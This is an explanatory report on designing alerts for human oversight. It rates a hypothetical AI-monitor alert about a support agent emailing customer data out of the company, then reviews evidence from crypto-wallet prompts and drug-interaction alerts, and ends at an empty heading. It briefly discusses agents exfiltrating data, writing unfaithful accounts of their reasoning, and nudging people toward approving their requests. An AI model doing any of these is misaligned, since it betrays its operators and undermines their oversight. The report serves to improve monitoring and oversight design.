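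Rule 2 is to use words that people already know, but "data_exfil_v2" is a label that engineers wrote for themselves. The fault is major (3) but not catastrophic, because a confused manager can ask an engineer while the email waits. IMDA describes a good model for the repair in CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. When CodeBuddy proposes a long database command, it explains in plain language that the command will make a compressed backup, that the user will have to enter a password, and that the original database will not change. The support alert could begin, "The support agent is trying to email customer data outside the company."

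Nielsen's older wording of rule 3, user control and freedom, describes a clearly marked "emergency exit" from an unwanted state. This alert gives an unsure manager only two choices, releasing the data or cutting off 12 customers. The manager can still leave the alert unanswered, which keeps the rating at 3. The repair adds one button that keeps the email on hold and another that blocks only this email. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) says people should also be able to undo their own interventions, so a manager who blocks the email by mistake needs a way to let the agent try again.

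"Dismiss" breaks rule 4, consistency. On a phone, dismissing a notification only removes it, but here it sends thousands of people's details to a stranger. This is also a catastrophe (severity 4), because familiarity with other software makes the mistake more likely. The button should be labelled with its action, "Send the email anyway."

Even a manager who understands both buttons could hit the wrong one, since they sit side by side and look alike. This problem is major (3) under rule 5, error prevention, because slips are rarer than misunderstandings but this one can't be undone. Microsoft's *Confirmations*, a design guide from the Windows 7 era, recommends that security confirmations default to not proceeding. In the repaired version, pressing Enter keeps the email on hold, and the button that sends it is set apart from the rest.

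The manager would also have to remember, or look up elsewhere, what is in the file and whether the agent has emailed this address before. That breaks rule 6, recognition rather than recall, and the problem is major (3) because the right answer depends on those facts. The alert should include them. If the monitor lacks a fact, such as who asked for the file, the alert should mark it as unknown.

Rule 7, on shortcuts for experienced users, matters least (1) because a support manager sees few alerts. Someone who handles fifty alerts a day would want to forward a case to the security team in one click with the details attached. That shortcut is fairly safe because it speeds up asking for help but does not speed up approval.

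The alert violates rule 8, minimalist design, even though it is only four words long. The rule concerns relevance, and the manager has no use for a score or a policy name. The rating is only 2 because deleting them would leave the manager no better informed. They belong behind a "Show details" link, where engineers can find them.

Nielsen wrote rule 9 for error messages, but it also applies when the possible error is the agent's, because the manager needs to know what the problem is and what to do about it. The alert gives no advice, so a manager who understands the danger may still not know what to do next. That makes the fault major (3). It is also easy to overlook, and most evaluators in Nielsen's telephone banking study missed a similar one. Adding a sentence of advice would fix it: "If you don't know why the agent is sending this, keep it on hold and ask security."

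Finally, the alert offers no help, which breaks rule 10. The problem is minor (2) because a good alert should rarely need any. A link called "How to check an export" could open a short list of concrete steps, such as looking up the recipient in the company's list of suppliers.

### The finished alert

With all ten repairs, the manager would see this message:

| Part of the alert | Text |
|---|---|
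| Headline | The support agent is trying to email customer data outside the company. |
| What happened | At 2:10 pm the agent read 4,000 customer records and copied them into a file. It then wrote an email to Northgate Data with the file attached. It has never emailed Northgate Data before. |
| What is at stake | The file contains names, home addresses and order histories. You cannot get it back once the email goes out. |
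| What is unknown | The monitor does not know who asked for the file, or whether Northgate Data has a right to it. |
| Has the agent sent it? | No. The email will stay on hold until someone decides. The agent is still helping other customers. |
| Advice | If you don't know why the agent is sending this, keep it on hold and ask security. |

Below the message are four buttons, each with its consequences beside it:

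| Button | What it does | Can you undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep on hold and ask security (default) | Forwards this alert to the security team. The email waits. | Yes. You can still send or block the email. |
| Block this email | Cancels the email. The agent carries on with its other work. | Yes. You can let the agent try again. |
| Stop the agent | Cancels the email and ends 12 customer chats. | Partly. You can restart the agent, but the customers will have to start again. |
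| Send the email anyway | The file leaves the company immediately. | No. |

### Where the rules conflict

The new message is about thirty times as long as the old one. Rule 8 is a reason to shorten it, while rules 1, 6 and 9 are reasons to add to it. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, found the same tension in their analysis of 22 agent systems. Too little detail undermines oversight, and too much overwhelms people. IMDA recommends short approval requests that leave out long logs and raw data but still include useful details such as the risk of the action or a confidence score. Microsoft's old guide recommends putting advanced information behind a "Show details" button, but warns against hiding anything people need, because they might not find it.

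A reasonable test for keeping a line in the alert is whether it could change the manager's choice. By this test, the alert would keep the recipient's name and drop the policy's name. The test doesn't settle every case, because the time of day means little to the manager but could help the security team match the alert to a log.

Shortcuts conflict with error prevention. Designers usually label a button with the action it performs, so that people can respond without reading much. This can backfire. In an example from Microsoft's guide, someone who has just chosen to uninstall a program sees a message that gives a reason not to, with a button marked "Uninstall". They think "of course" and click. Changing the label to "Uninstall anyway" signals that there is a reason to stop, as does the "anyway" in the support alert.

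A button marked "Always allow emails to Northgate Data" would be a more tempting and more dangerous shortcut, since it would also cover any file the agent sent there later, including files it shouldn't send. CodeBuddy limits a similar risk. A developer can approve a type of command in advance, such as one that fetches a web page, but CodeBuddy can ask for approval again if a later command of that type also writes an unexpected file. IMDA also suggests adding friction to the riskiest decisions by making people write a justification before they approve or reject. Unlike a word such as "anyway", this requirement slows careful managers as much as careless ones.

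Error prevention can also go too far. A second prompt after "Send the email anyway", asking "Are you sure?", would catch some slips. But Microsoft warns that people learn to answer frequent confirmations without thinking, and recommends removing any confirmation that people answer the same way about 98% of the time. Suppose 1 in 100 of the emails the monitor holds is a real problem. A manager who always judged correctly would press "Send" 99% of the time, so by this test the company should remove the prompt, even though it might stop the one problem email. Microsoft allows possible exceptions for security, legal and safety matters. Prompts from AI monitors will often fall under these exceptions, so the general rule against needless confirmations gives their designers little guidance.

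The guide lists undo as an alternative to a confirmation. If outgoing email waited ten minutes in an outbox, the manager could retrieve a file sent by mistake, and a second prompt wouldn't be needed. According to the guide, undo isn't enough if people don't realise they have made a mistake, so the screen would also have to show clearly what was about to be sent and to whom.

The company also has to choose which actions should trigger a prompt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people cannot approve every action as agents' tasks grow longer, and recommends matching human decisions to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five considerations: whether the action is reversible, how far its effects reach, how confident the agent is about what the user wants, how much the action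 costs, and whether it is new. By these standards, the email should trigger a prompt because it is irreversible, reaches outside the company and has no precedent.

Reading the records probably wouldn't warrant an alert, since the guide treats reading files as reversible. But the email is dangerous only because of what the agent read, so the monitor has to link the two steps before anyone can write a useful alert.

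### A well-designed false alarm

Now suppose Northgate Data runs the company's customer satisfaction survey, and its contract entitles it to this file on the first of every month. A script used to send the file, but the company has just given the job to the support agent, so the monitor has no record of the agent doing it before. The redesigned alert is then a false alarm, even though every sentence in it is still true and an evaluator would find nothing to correct.

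If the manager blocks the email, that is another false alarm, and the survey goes out late. If the manager asks security, somebody finds the contract and releases the file, perhaps half an hour later. With the original alert, a manager who pressed "Dismiss" out of habit would have reached the right result in a second, but would also have let the data leak if the agent had been stealing it.

Both cases look identical on the screen, so the manager needs to know about the survey to tell them apart. Rule 6 could be read as requiring the alert to show any scheduled job that explains the export, and an evaluator who knew about the contract would certainly suggest this. But the suggestion would come from knowing the business, and carrying it out would require giving the monitor access to the job schedule.

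### What an evaluator cannot see on the screen

Inspecting the alert doesn't show whether the threshold makes sense. If the company had set it at 0.90, the email would have gone out without an alert, however good the design. Inspection also doesn't show how accurate the monitor is, because evaluators only look at alerts that exist and never see the emails that the monitor wrongly let through.

Rule 2 might lead a designer to replace "Anomaly 0.87" with "87% likely to be a data leak", which is much easier to understand but may be false. An anomaly score often measures only how unusual some behaviour is. It can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 87% of the alerts scored around 0.87 concern real trouble.

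The company could check this against its own records. Suppose it finds 200 past alerts with scores between 0.85 and 0.89, and 30 of them were real trouble. That is 15%, far below 87%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 21%. With only 20 past alerts, 3 of them real, the share would still be 15%, but the interval would run from about 3% to 38%. More accurate wording for the alert would be "Of the last 200 alerts like this one, 30 were real trouble." An evaluator couldn't write this from the screen alone, because the counts come from the company's records.

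The alert's explanation may also be untrue. *Against User Error* (Hunter, 2026) retells the case of a radiotherapy technician who mistyped one letter and corrected it within eight seconds. This rare key sequence left the beam at full power without the metal plate that made it safe, while the screen showed the correct mode. After she fired, the machine displayed "Malfunction 54". She took this to mean the patient had received no treatment and tried again. The beam hit him three times, and he died four months later. An evaluator could have criticised the error code under rule 9. Rule 1 would have been little help, because the screen did show a status, though an incorrect one.

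AI agents make this harder because many write accounts of their own reasoning, which IMDA warns may not faithfully explain what the agents did. Feng and colleagues add that an agent might learn to nudge people toward approving its requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that having a human in the loop only works if that person can independently see what is happening in it. In the support alert, the number of records should therefore come from the database's access log, and "Show details" should open that log rather than a summary written by the agent, which would be easier to read but much less reliable.

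Evaluators also see an alert for the first time, whereas an operator may be seeing it for the hundredth. Hunter describes an Oregon prison where birds and wind had set off the fence alarm almost every day. When a prisoner climbed the fence, the alarm worked, but the guards didn't move. Psychologists call this fall in attention habituation. An inspection of an hour or two is too short to reveal it.

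### Guidelines written for AI

Nielsen (2023), in *The 10 Usability Heuristics Reimagined*, notes that his list has not changed since 1994. By 2019, researchers at Microsoft thought that AI needed its own guidelines. Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, argued that AI products make two established principles hard to follow: consistency, when a system keeps learning, and error prevention, when its guesses are often wrong. The team reduced 168 recommendations to 18 guidelines, then asked 49 people who worked in or studied interface design to look for examples in 20 popular products, such as music recommenders and email filters. They found 313 cases where a product followed a guideline and 277 where it broke one.

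Two of these guidelines expose faults in the finished support alert. An evaluator applying the second, "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do", would ask how often the monitor is wrong and would want the line about the last 200 alerts. The sixteenth calls for showing people how their actions will affect the system's future behaviour. The alert doesn't show whether "Send the email anyway" makes the monitor ignore Northgate Data from then on, as "Confirm safe" in Microsoft's own security product does for similar activity.

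Evaluators still can't judge an alert's threshold from the interface. Amershi and colleagues deliberately left out principles that developers have to apply inside the model, such as weighing the costs and benefits of acting under uncertainty, because an evaluator can't easily check them. Some of their participants also found it hard to judge in a single session whether a product "adapts cautiously", just as it is hard to judge how people will respond to an alert the hundredth time they see it. The team expected high-risk fields to need specialised rules, and separate lists now exist for areas such as cryptocurrency wallets and medical alerts.

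Nielsen thinks teams should keep his heuristics and add to them. In *UX Roundup*, Nielsen (2026) discussed a comparison of five sets of guidelines, in which Nikolaos Avouris and Christos Sintoris of the University of Patras had language models classify each guideline by the human need it mainly serves. About 46% of Nielsen's rules mainly protect people's limited memory and attention, compared with 23% of Microsoft's, which put more weight on communication between person and system. The percentages are rough, since human experts agreed with the models on only 60% of the guidelines they checked. Based on this comparison, Nielsen recommends a normal heuristic evaluation followed by a second pass that checks whether the system explains itself, shows its uncertainty, and lets users override it. The support alert would do well on explanation and override. It would do only moderately well on uncertainty,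 because it shows what information the monitor lacks about the file but not how often the monitor is wrong.

Rules for AI agents cover some of the remaining gaps. Microsoft's *UX design for agents* recommends showing how certain an agent is, and why, so that people don't rely on it too much. This is sound advice if the stated certainty is calibrated, but a design team could follow it by displaying a meaningless score such as 0.87. Feng and colleagues go further than rule 3 on what stopping an agent should mean. The agent might halt at once, finish its current step, or roll back what it has just done. The support alert should specify which of these "Stop the agent" means, because one of those 12 customers could be halfway through a refund.

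*Establishing Heuristics for Improving the Usability of GUI Machine Learning Tools* (Yamani, Alshammare and Baslyman, 2024) presents 14 heuristics for tools that let beginners build machine-learning models without programming. It extends Nielsen's list because the screen introduces these users to concepts they have never learned, so it has to teach as well as work. The same reason applies to support managers.

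Of these rule sets, IMDA's does the most to address how people respond after seeing many alerts. It recommends tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. Few rejections or very quick responses may mean that people are approving actions without thinking. These figures are useful warning signs, but they can't show whether the decisions were right. Suppose a manager handles 1,000 requests, 10 of which are harmful, and rejects 10. The rejection rate is 1% whether the manager rejected the harmful requests or 10 harmless ones. To find out whether the decisions were right, the company would have to check what happened in each case or mix in test cases with known answers.

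There is little evidence that any of these guidelines improve decisions. Amershi and colleagues tested whether evaluators could understand their guidelines and find examples of them. Paimann, Valarini and Juhl (2026) came closer to testing designs on users in *Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context*. At the software company SAP, they drew up eight principles for business agents, and the people they surveyed put human control first. They then showed 107 people pairs of screens from an agent that plans how to load trucks, and asked which screen they preferred. Detailed information about the agent's progress, reasoning and sources made people 38 percentage points more likely to choose a screen. A warning on low-confidence recommendations added 22 points. A button to stop or pause the agent added only 5, which was borderline statistically significant, even though 86% of those surveyed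 had said the ability to intervene or override was important. People may value a stop button mainly when something is going wrong, and nothing went wrong in this experiment. Participants also didn't have to spot a badly loaded truck, so the study doesn't show whether the screens they preferred would have helped them do so.

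## Did clearer warnings change what cryptocurrency wallet users signed?

A cryptocurrency wallet is an app or browser extension that holds the secret keys to someone's digital money. When a website sends the wallet a request, the wallet shows a confirmation prompt, and the owner agrees by clicking to sign. The wallet then produces a digital signature, which proves that the holder of the key approved the request. Some signatures only log the owner in to a website. Others make a payment, or let a program withdraw any amount of a currency at any time. A mistake is usually irreversible because payments are recorded on a blockchain, a shared public ledger whose past entries nobody can change. The owner can later cancel a program's permission to withdraw money, but can't get back what it has already taken.

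The support manager faced much the same choice over the held email. Wallet prompts are useful evidence because researchers have measured what people decide when the wording improves, although these prompts concern a website's request rather than an AI agent's behaviour.

### The redesigned prompt

Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, first studied how people handle ordinary wallet prompts. In a survey of 50 people, 78% said they checked the amount and 71% the recipient's address, but few looked at details such as when a permission expires. Another 30 people then saw simulated screens from MetaMask, a popular wallet, and chose whether to sign. Of these, 40% signed a phishing request, which is a scammer's request made to look legitimate. Only slightly more, 46.7%, signed a harmless login.

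Qin and Duan's remedy is a program that reads each request before the wallet displays it. The program identifies the type of request, who would receive what permission, and for how long. It compares these facts with known risky patterns, then fills in a sentence template. The result appears in a panel beside the usual MetaMask screen. The panel starts with a plain summary, for example that the owner is about to let a trading service spend up to 100 digital dollars on their behalf. Details such as the deadline appear below, and a green, yellow or red label shows the level of risk, with a short reason.

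The warnings are consistent with several of Nielsen's heuristics. The summary uses familiar language (heuristic 2), and the details save people from having to look up or remember information (heuristic 6). Qin and Duan cite a book by Nielsen among their design guidelines, but they didn't test the ten heuristics as a set.

For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 128 people online who had signed blockchain transactions before. Half were randomly assigned to a copy of MetaMask's standard screen and half to the redesigned one. Everyone decided whether to sign the same six requests, which experts had already sorted by risk. The requests appeared in random order, and there was no time limit.

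| Request | Risk | Signed with standard screen | Signed with redesigned screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to an online marketplace | Low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible | Low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote on a community proposal | Medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Move money between blockchains | Medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Give an app unlimited access to a currency | High | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | High | 32.7% | 17.7% |

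Qin and Duan report an average accuracy of 84.2% with the redesigned screen, against 67.9% with the standard one. People signed fewer of the dangerous requests and more of the harmless ones. Across all six requests, they signed about the same share, 54% with the redesigned screen and 55% with the standard one.

### Better discrimination or more caution?

The sign rates make it possible to estimate d', the measure of how well people tell real trouble from harmless behaviour. Here a hit means refusing a high-risk request, and a false alarm means refusing a low-risk one. With the standard screen, people refused 65.4% of the high-risk requests and 40.4% of the low-risk ones. With the redesigned screen, they refused 86.3% and 10.8%. So

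standard screen: d' = z(0.654) − z(0.404) = 0.40 + 0.24 ≈ 0.6

redesigned screen: d' = z(0.863) − z(0.108) = 1.09 + 1.24 ≈ 2.3

Participants discriminated much better with the redesigned screen but were no more inclined to refuse in general, since the bias, c, is close to zero in both groups (−0.08 and +0.07). False alarms fell by almost three quarters, which extra caution alone could not explain.

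These values are only illustrative because they pool all participants' answers. Each participant saw just two high-risk and two low-risk requests, too few to calculate an individual d', and pooling can distort the result when people differ in caution. For example, a nervous user with a hit rate of 0.98 and a false-alarm rate of 0.50 has a d' of about 2.05, as does a relaxed user with rates of 0.50 and 0.02. Their pooled rates of 0.74 and 0.26 give a d' of only 1.29. If caution varied more among people who saw the standard screen, that difference would account for part of the gap between the groups.

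The calculation also leaves out the two medium-risk requests, for which Qin and Duan don't define a right answer. Both had an ordinary purpose, and if signing them was the right choice, d' becomes about 0.8 with the standard screen and 1.7 with the redesigned one. That is still a large improvement, but c also moves from zero to about −0.2, a slight shift toward refusing. Most of this shift comes from the request to move money between blockchains, which 27% of people refused with the standard screen and 49% with the redesigned one. A yellow label gives people a reason to worry but no guidance on what to do about it. Nine participants said they wanted clearer reasons for the medium and low ratings.

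### The summary or the coloured label?

The redesigned screen added the plain summary and the risk label together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The participants' comments suggest that the label contributed more. Qin and Duan analysed comments from the 64 people who used the redesigned screen and found that 48 mentioned the risk labels or colours, and 12 mentioned the summaries.

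The ratings people gave after each decision fit this. For the request to move money between blockchains, the average clarity rating hardly changed (3.69 out of 5 with the standard screen, 3.80 with the redesigned one), yet far fewer people signed. For the phishing request, clarity rose only from 3.31 to 3.61, while perceived risk rose from 3.54 to 4.39. Many people seem to have become more wary of these two requests without understanding them much better. The login's clarity rating rose more, from 3.42 to 4.16, so the summary may have improved understanding more there.

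A summary gives the operator facts to weigh, whereas a label gives the system's verdict. Qin and Duan describe no task with a wrong label, so someone who signed everything green and refused everything red, without reading any of the text, would have scored perfectly on the low-risk and high-risk requests. Qin and Duan conclude that participants trusted the system because they understood its reasoning, but the results are equally compatible with automation bias. One participant remarked that a mistaken explanation would be worse than none.

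Participants' average rating for mental demand fell from 67.8 to 42.6 out of 100. The panel may have done the translation for them, or they may have stopped checking. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. People with the standard screen rated their confidence at 3.90 out of 5 on the phishing request, although about a third of them signed it.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving one group only the summaries and another only the labels. They could also put a green label on a phishing request. If people with a good summary still refused it, the summary would be helping them judge for themselves.

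### How far the result can be trusted

Conditions in the experiment were also favourable in other ways. Of the participants, 66% had a background in information technology, and about three quarters had used wallets for more than a year. A support manager without that experience might benefit less from the same panel. A third of the requests were dangerous, far more than most people would meet in daily use, and judging requests was the participants' only task.

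No money was at stake, so participants lost nothing by signing a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. The lack of consequences for refusing may be why people with the standard screen turned down 40% of the harmless requests. Someone who actually wanted to log in to a marketplace would probably be more willing to sign. The experiment may therefore overstate how many false alarms a better screen could prevent in real use.

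The paper's own numbers also disagree in several places:

- It reports 128 participants, 64 in each group, but the sign rates only fit groups of 52 and 51, and several of its statistical tests use a total of 103.
- The text numbers the two dangerous requests differently from the table, and calls one of them a vote where the table has the phishing request.
- According to the text, people took 53.6 seconds per request with the redesigned screen and 46.8 with the standard one. The table of times gives averages of 53.5 and 52.5, which is almost no difference.
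- The text puts both groups' accuracy above 85% on low-risk and medium-risk requests. In the table, people with the standard screen signed only 58% to 73% of them.

The headline accuracy figures don't follow from the sign rates either. If only the low-risk and high-risk requests are counted, accuracy would be 62.5% with the standard screen and 87.7% with the redesigned one. If signing also counts as correct for the medium-risk requests, the figures become 65.4% and 78.1%.

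The redesigned screen does better in every version, so the errors make the size of the improvement more doubtful than its direction. A bigger worry is that Qin and Duan don't explain why 25 people are missing from the sign rates. If the reason is related to how those people answered, the comparison could be unfair. The smaller sample of 103 also weakens one of the main results, because the fall in signing for the phishing request could plausibly be due to chance (p is about 0.08 in a simple test). Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the fall in signing for the unlimited access request.

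Despite these problems, this is a rare study in which researchers rewrote a prompt and then counted right and wrong decisions. It is fairly good evidence that a plain summary with an accurate risk label helps experienced users tell good requests from bad ones. It offers little evidence about what happens when the label is wrong or missing, which is common in real wallets.

### What real wallets warn about

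Guan and Li (2025), in *Ethereum Crypto Wallets under Address Poisoning*, tested 53 wallets for Ethereum, a major blockchain, against address poisoning, a scam that exploits how wallets shorten addresses. An Ethereum address has 40 characters, so wallets usually show only the first few and the last few. A scammer generates addresses until one matches the visible characters of an address the victim deals with, then uses it to send the victim a tiny or worthless payment. The scammer's address then appears in the victim's transaction history, where its shortened form looks the same as the real one. If the victim later copies it to make a payment, the money goes to the scammer. Such scams have cost victims more than $100 million.

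Guan and Li carried out the scam on their own account. They needed over 200,000 attempts to generate two addresses that began and ended with the same characters. They then tried to send money from each wallet to their new phishing address, which nobody had reported, and to a well-known one that a public database had flagged.

| Response to the payment | Wallets |
|---|---|
| Explicit warning of high risk, for the flagged address only | 3 |
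| Message that the address is unknown, which the user must confirm | 4 |
| Reminder that the address is unknown, with no need to confirm | 4 |
| No warning | 42 |

None of the wallets explicitly identified the new phishing address as dangerous. OKX, one of the three in the top row, showed a reminder that the address was unknown. That is true of every first payment to a new person, so the reminder does little to help users recognize a scam. The three explicit warnings depended on someone else having reported the address. Better wording would not have helped with the new address, because these wallets had not detected anything wrong with it.

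Guan and Li tested software, not people, so their results don't show how many users would have heeded the warnings. Wallet makers may also have improved their products since then, as eight had already confirmed the problems and discussed plans to fix them when the paper was written.

*WalletProbe* (2025) reports that twelve wallet extensions still allowed an outdated signing method without any warning, although scams that used it had already taken more than $70 million. The method shows the user only an unreadable string of characters, which can conceal a transfer of money. *WalletProbe* also argues that automatic alerts discourage people from checking requests themselves, so a harmful request that the alerts miss looks safe. If that is right, Qin and Duan's panel could make some decisions worse by putting a green label on an attack it failed to recognise, though neither study measured this.

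### Heuristics written for blockchain applications

Several designers have written usability rules for this field. The Ethereum project's website has a list, *7 heuristics for Web3 interface design*, to use alongside Nielsen's ten. ("Web3" means websites and apps built on blockchains.) Some of the rules restate Nielsen's, such as giving feedback after every action and using terms that people understand. Others are new, such as always showing which blockchain network the user is connected to. The page gives an example of each rule but no measurements of its effect.

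The page recommends combining "Approve" with other actions where possible, to keep actions short. "Approve" is usually the step at which a user lets an app spend a currency, and unlimited approval was one of the two dangerous requests in Qin and Duan's experiment. Combining the steps could make careful signing harder because it removes a chance to notice what the app is requesting.

*The Development of User-Centric Design Guidelines for Web3 Applications* (2025), by two researchers at the Politecnico di Milano, presents a longer list of 14 heuristics based on 31 academic and industry sources. One heuristic, on safety, calls for warnings before irreversible actions. Two evaluators used the list to inspect 25 applications, rating the severity of problems from 0 to 4. Wallets did well, averaging 1.15 against 1.74 overall. However, the evaluators also concluded that wallets need special criteria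 for signing transactions, which the list lacked, so a low score doesn't show that a wallet's prompts are safe.

MetaMask shows how an interface can impress evaluators while leaving its users poorly equipped for their most important decision, whether to sign. The evaluators praised it for setting the standard in clear transactions. Yet when Qin and Duan gave people a copy of its signing screen, about a third signed each dangerous request, and MetaMask was also among the 42 wallets that gave Guan and Li no warning. The comparison is imperfect because the evaluators looked at the whole application, while Qin and Duan used a simulation.

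The Milan researchers' first draft also recommended shortening addresses to make them easier to read. This follows Nielsen's rule on minimalist design, but shortened addresses let scammers pass off one address as another. An evaluator with a list of general rules would probably approve of the shorter address, and would need to know about the scam to see that the missing characters could change the user's choice.

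The researchers later asked seven experts to use revised guidelines while sketching a wallet for beginners. Six of the seven designed from experience and consulted the guidelines afterward to check for gaps. Six also found the guidelines too dense. Nobody tested the sketches with beginners, so this study doesn't measure any effect on their decisions.

### Dashboards that watch a wallet

*CryptoGuard* (Chakravorty, Kropczynski and Elsayed, 2025) describes a prototype for people without technical training, which is the closest match in this field to an AI monitoring dashboard. The prototype shows recent logins and transactions, highlights suspicious ones in red and puts a "Report" link beside each. From there, the user can choose to freeze the account, provide details, escalate the case or reverse a transaction. Usability heuristics informed the design, and the paper cites Nielsen.

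Chakravorty and colleagues write that heuristics can support "rapid and confident decision-making", but their project can't test this. Their prototype is a set of linked pictures with invented alerts. They hadn't built the detector or tested the design on users, and they report no heuristic evaluation of it. Speed and confidence alone would also be the wrong things to measure, given how confident Qin and Duan's participants were about the phishing request.

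The option to reverse a transaction shows why an evaluator has to understand the underlying system. It seems to satisfy Nielsen's heuristic on user control, which calls for undo, but a wallet can't normally reverse a payment once the blockchain has recorded it. A user who believed the button worked might take more risks. The prototype also targets cryptojacking, in which an attacker secretly uses someone's device to generate cryptocurrency. This may leave no trace in the victim's logins or payments, so the dashboard could monitor the wrong activity even if it followed every heuristic.

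*Human-Centered LLM-Agent System for Detecting Anomalous Digital Asset Transactions* (Na, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a working detector. A user types a question, such as whether anything in their wallet looked suspicious over the past week. One language model turns the question into a structured search, a conventional machine-learning model scores each transaction, and a second language model explains the scores. The developers used records of 387,419 Bitcoin transactions, about 18% of them labelled anomalous.

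In one example from Na and colleagues, the system attributes a transaction's anomaly score of 0.84 to repeated large transfers to unverified parties at quiet times of day. This is much better than a number alone, since users can check whether they made those transfers. But the message doesn't explain what 0.84 means or include advice on what to do. Users can also ask for a better explanation, but their feedback changes only the wording, not the score. A user who points out that the transfers were legitimate may therefore get a clearer explanation of the same false alarm.

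## Did redesigning medical alerts change what clinicians did?

Suppose a patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and a doctor orders the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, which can make warfarin's effect dangerously strong. Prescribing software checks each new order against the patient's other drugs and a database of known interactions. If it finds a match, it usually interrupts the doctor with an alert. The alert describes the interaction and the harm it could cause, and often recommends monitoring the patient, changing a dose or stopping a drug (*Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, 2024). The doctor either accepts the alert by cancelling or changing the order, or overrides it by going ahead with the order unchanged.

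Hospitals log these responses, so researchers can study decisions about real patients, which they couldn't do in the wallet experiments. But the comparison with AI monitors is loose, because doctors know far more about drugs than a support manager knows about AI agents, and the alerts warn them about their own decisions rather than a machine's.

Override rates can be close to 100%. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (2026) counted 850,672 medication alerts in one hospital data set for 2023, of which staff overrode 98%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) found a 98.9% override rate for 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in the same year. Clinicians overrode alerts about life-threatening reactions almost as often, at 98.5%.

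### A redesign that halved errors in a simulation

*Applying human factors principles to alert design increases efficiency and reduces prescribing errors* (Russ, Zillich and colleagues, 2014) tested redesigned alerts against close copies of the ones prescribers used at work. The participants were 20 prescribers at a US Veterans Affairs medical centre, of whom 14 were physicians and the rest pharmacists and nurse practitioners. The redesign, based on guidelines for warning labels and on Nielsen's principles, arranged the warnings in a table, put details such as past allergic reactions beside them, removed the need to scroll, and showed each alert once instead of repeating it later.

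Each clinician treated the same three invented patients twice, at least two weeks apart, once with each design. Half started with the original. The team had decided beforehand which responses were correct. Ignoring a valid alert and acting on an inappropriate one both counted as errors.

| Measure | Original alerts | Redesigned alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing errors per person, out of a possible 11 (median) | 4 | 2 |
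| Time spent on alerts in the third scenario (median) | 85 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Perceived workload, out of 100 (mean) | 38.6 | 36.0 |

All three differences were statistically significant, although the difference in workload was small. The error count is the most useful result because it measures whether decisions were right. However, fewer errors may partly reflect greater caution rather than better judgment. Most of the possible errors were inappropriate prescriptions, so people who became more willing to stop any order would also have made fewer errors.

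Part of the improvement came from making alerts visible. With the original design, six prescribers missed a total of 19 alerts hidden below the visible part of a scrolling box. Two of these were appropriate warnings about critical interactions. The redesign also supplied information that the simulated record system lacked, such as which drugs to avoid when a patient's kidneys work poorly. The experiment therefore tested changes to layout and content together, and Russ and colleagues didn't measure the effect of each change.

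Two of the changes caused new problems. The designers had moved the "Accept order" and "Cancel order" buttons further apart to prevent slips, but two prescribers who said they wanted to proceed pressed "Cancel order" instead. They may have expected the button at the lower right to mean "next", as in much other software. The designers had also disabled "Accept order" until the prescriber gave a reason for overriding the alert, and three people needed help to get past their first one. Both changes resemble the advice for the support manager's alert to set the riskiest button apart and make people justify risky decisions. An evaluator applying the rule on error prevention could easily have approved both.

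The prescribers' opinions did not reflect their performance. They made half as many errors with the new alerts but rated their own performance and the alerts' usefulness about the same for both designs. They knew that the study was comparing alert designs, and nobody appeared to click past an alert without examining it. Prescribers are much less likely to examine every alert on a busy ward, where they see the same warnings every day.

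### A redesign that doctors overrode more often

In *User-Centered Design Improves the Usability of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, Luna, Rizzato Lede and colleagues (2017) tested a similar redesign outside the laboratory. They started with a heuristic evaluation of the existing alert, which revealed problems with minimalism, consistency, feedback, visibility and documentation, and then designed a new alert with doctors. The new alert did better than the old one in a laboratory test with invented patients, so they randomly assigned doctors at the Hospital Italiano de Buenos Aires to one version or the other during ordinary work.

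Doctors accepted 84 of 168 old alerts (50%) but only 42 of 142 new ones (30%). They also dealt with the new alerts faster, taking a median of 10 seconds compared with 17 for the old ones. The paper's abstract describes the new alerts as more effective and less efficient, but its tables show the opposite on both points.

The lower acceptance rate may not have been bad for patients. The old alert let doctors cancel the prescription or ignore the warning. The new one had an option to keep both drugs if they gave a reason and monitored the patient. Luna and colleagues counted choosing this option as an override, even though monitoring may sometimes have been the right choice. In interviews, doctors described prescribing the drugs anyway and watching for side effects, which the researchers called "safe omission". The trial didn't measure harm to patients, so it can't show how safe this was.

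The breakdown by risk offers some support for this explanation. For combinations that doctors should avoid, acceptance did not differ significantly between the two versions. The large drop was in a less severe group, where the database recommends modifying the treatment. Doctors accepted 48 of 109 old alerts in this group but only 1 of 80 new ones. That contrast is suspect, since the breakdown omits 23 of the 42 new alerts that doctors accepted. If all 23 belonged in this group, the acceptance rates would be 44% for old alerts and 23% for new ones.

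A new layout can also change how people handle alerts without clearly changing what they prescribe. In *How Regrouping Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry Layout Influences Physicians' Prescription Behavior*, a randomised trial, participants opened an average of 7.10 alerts with one layout and 4.35 with another. They also rejected fewer alerts with the first layout. But they corrected an average of 2.90 prescriptions with the first layout and 2.33 with the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

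### Why a correlation across hospitals isn't enough

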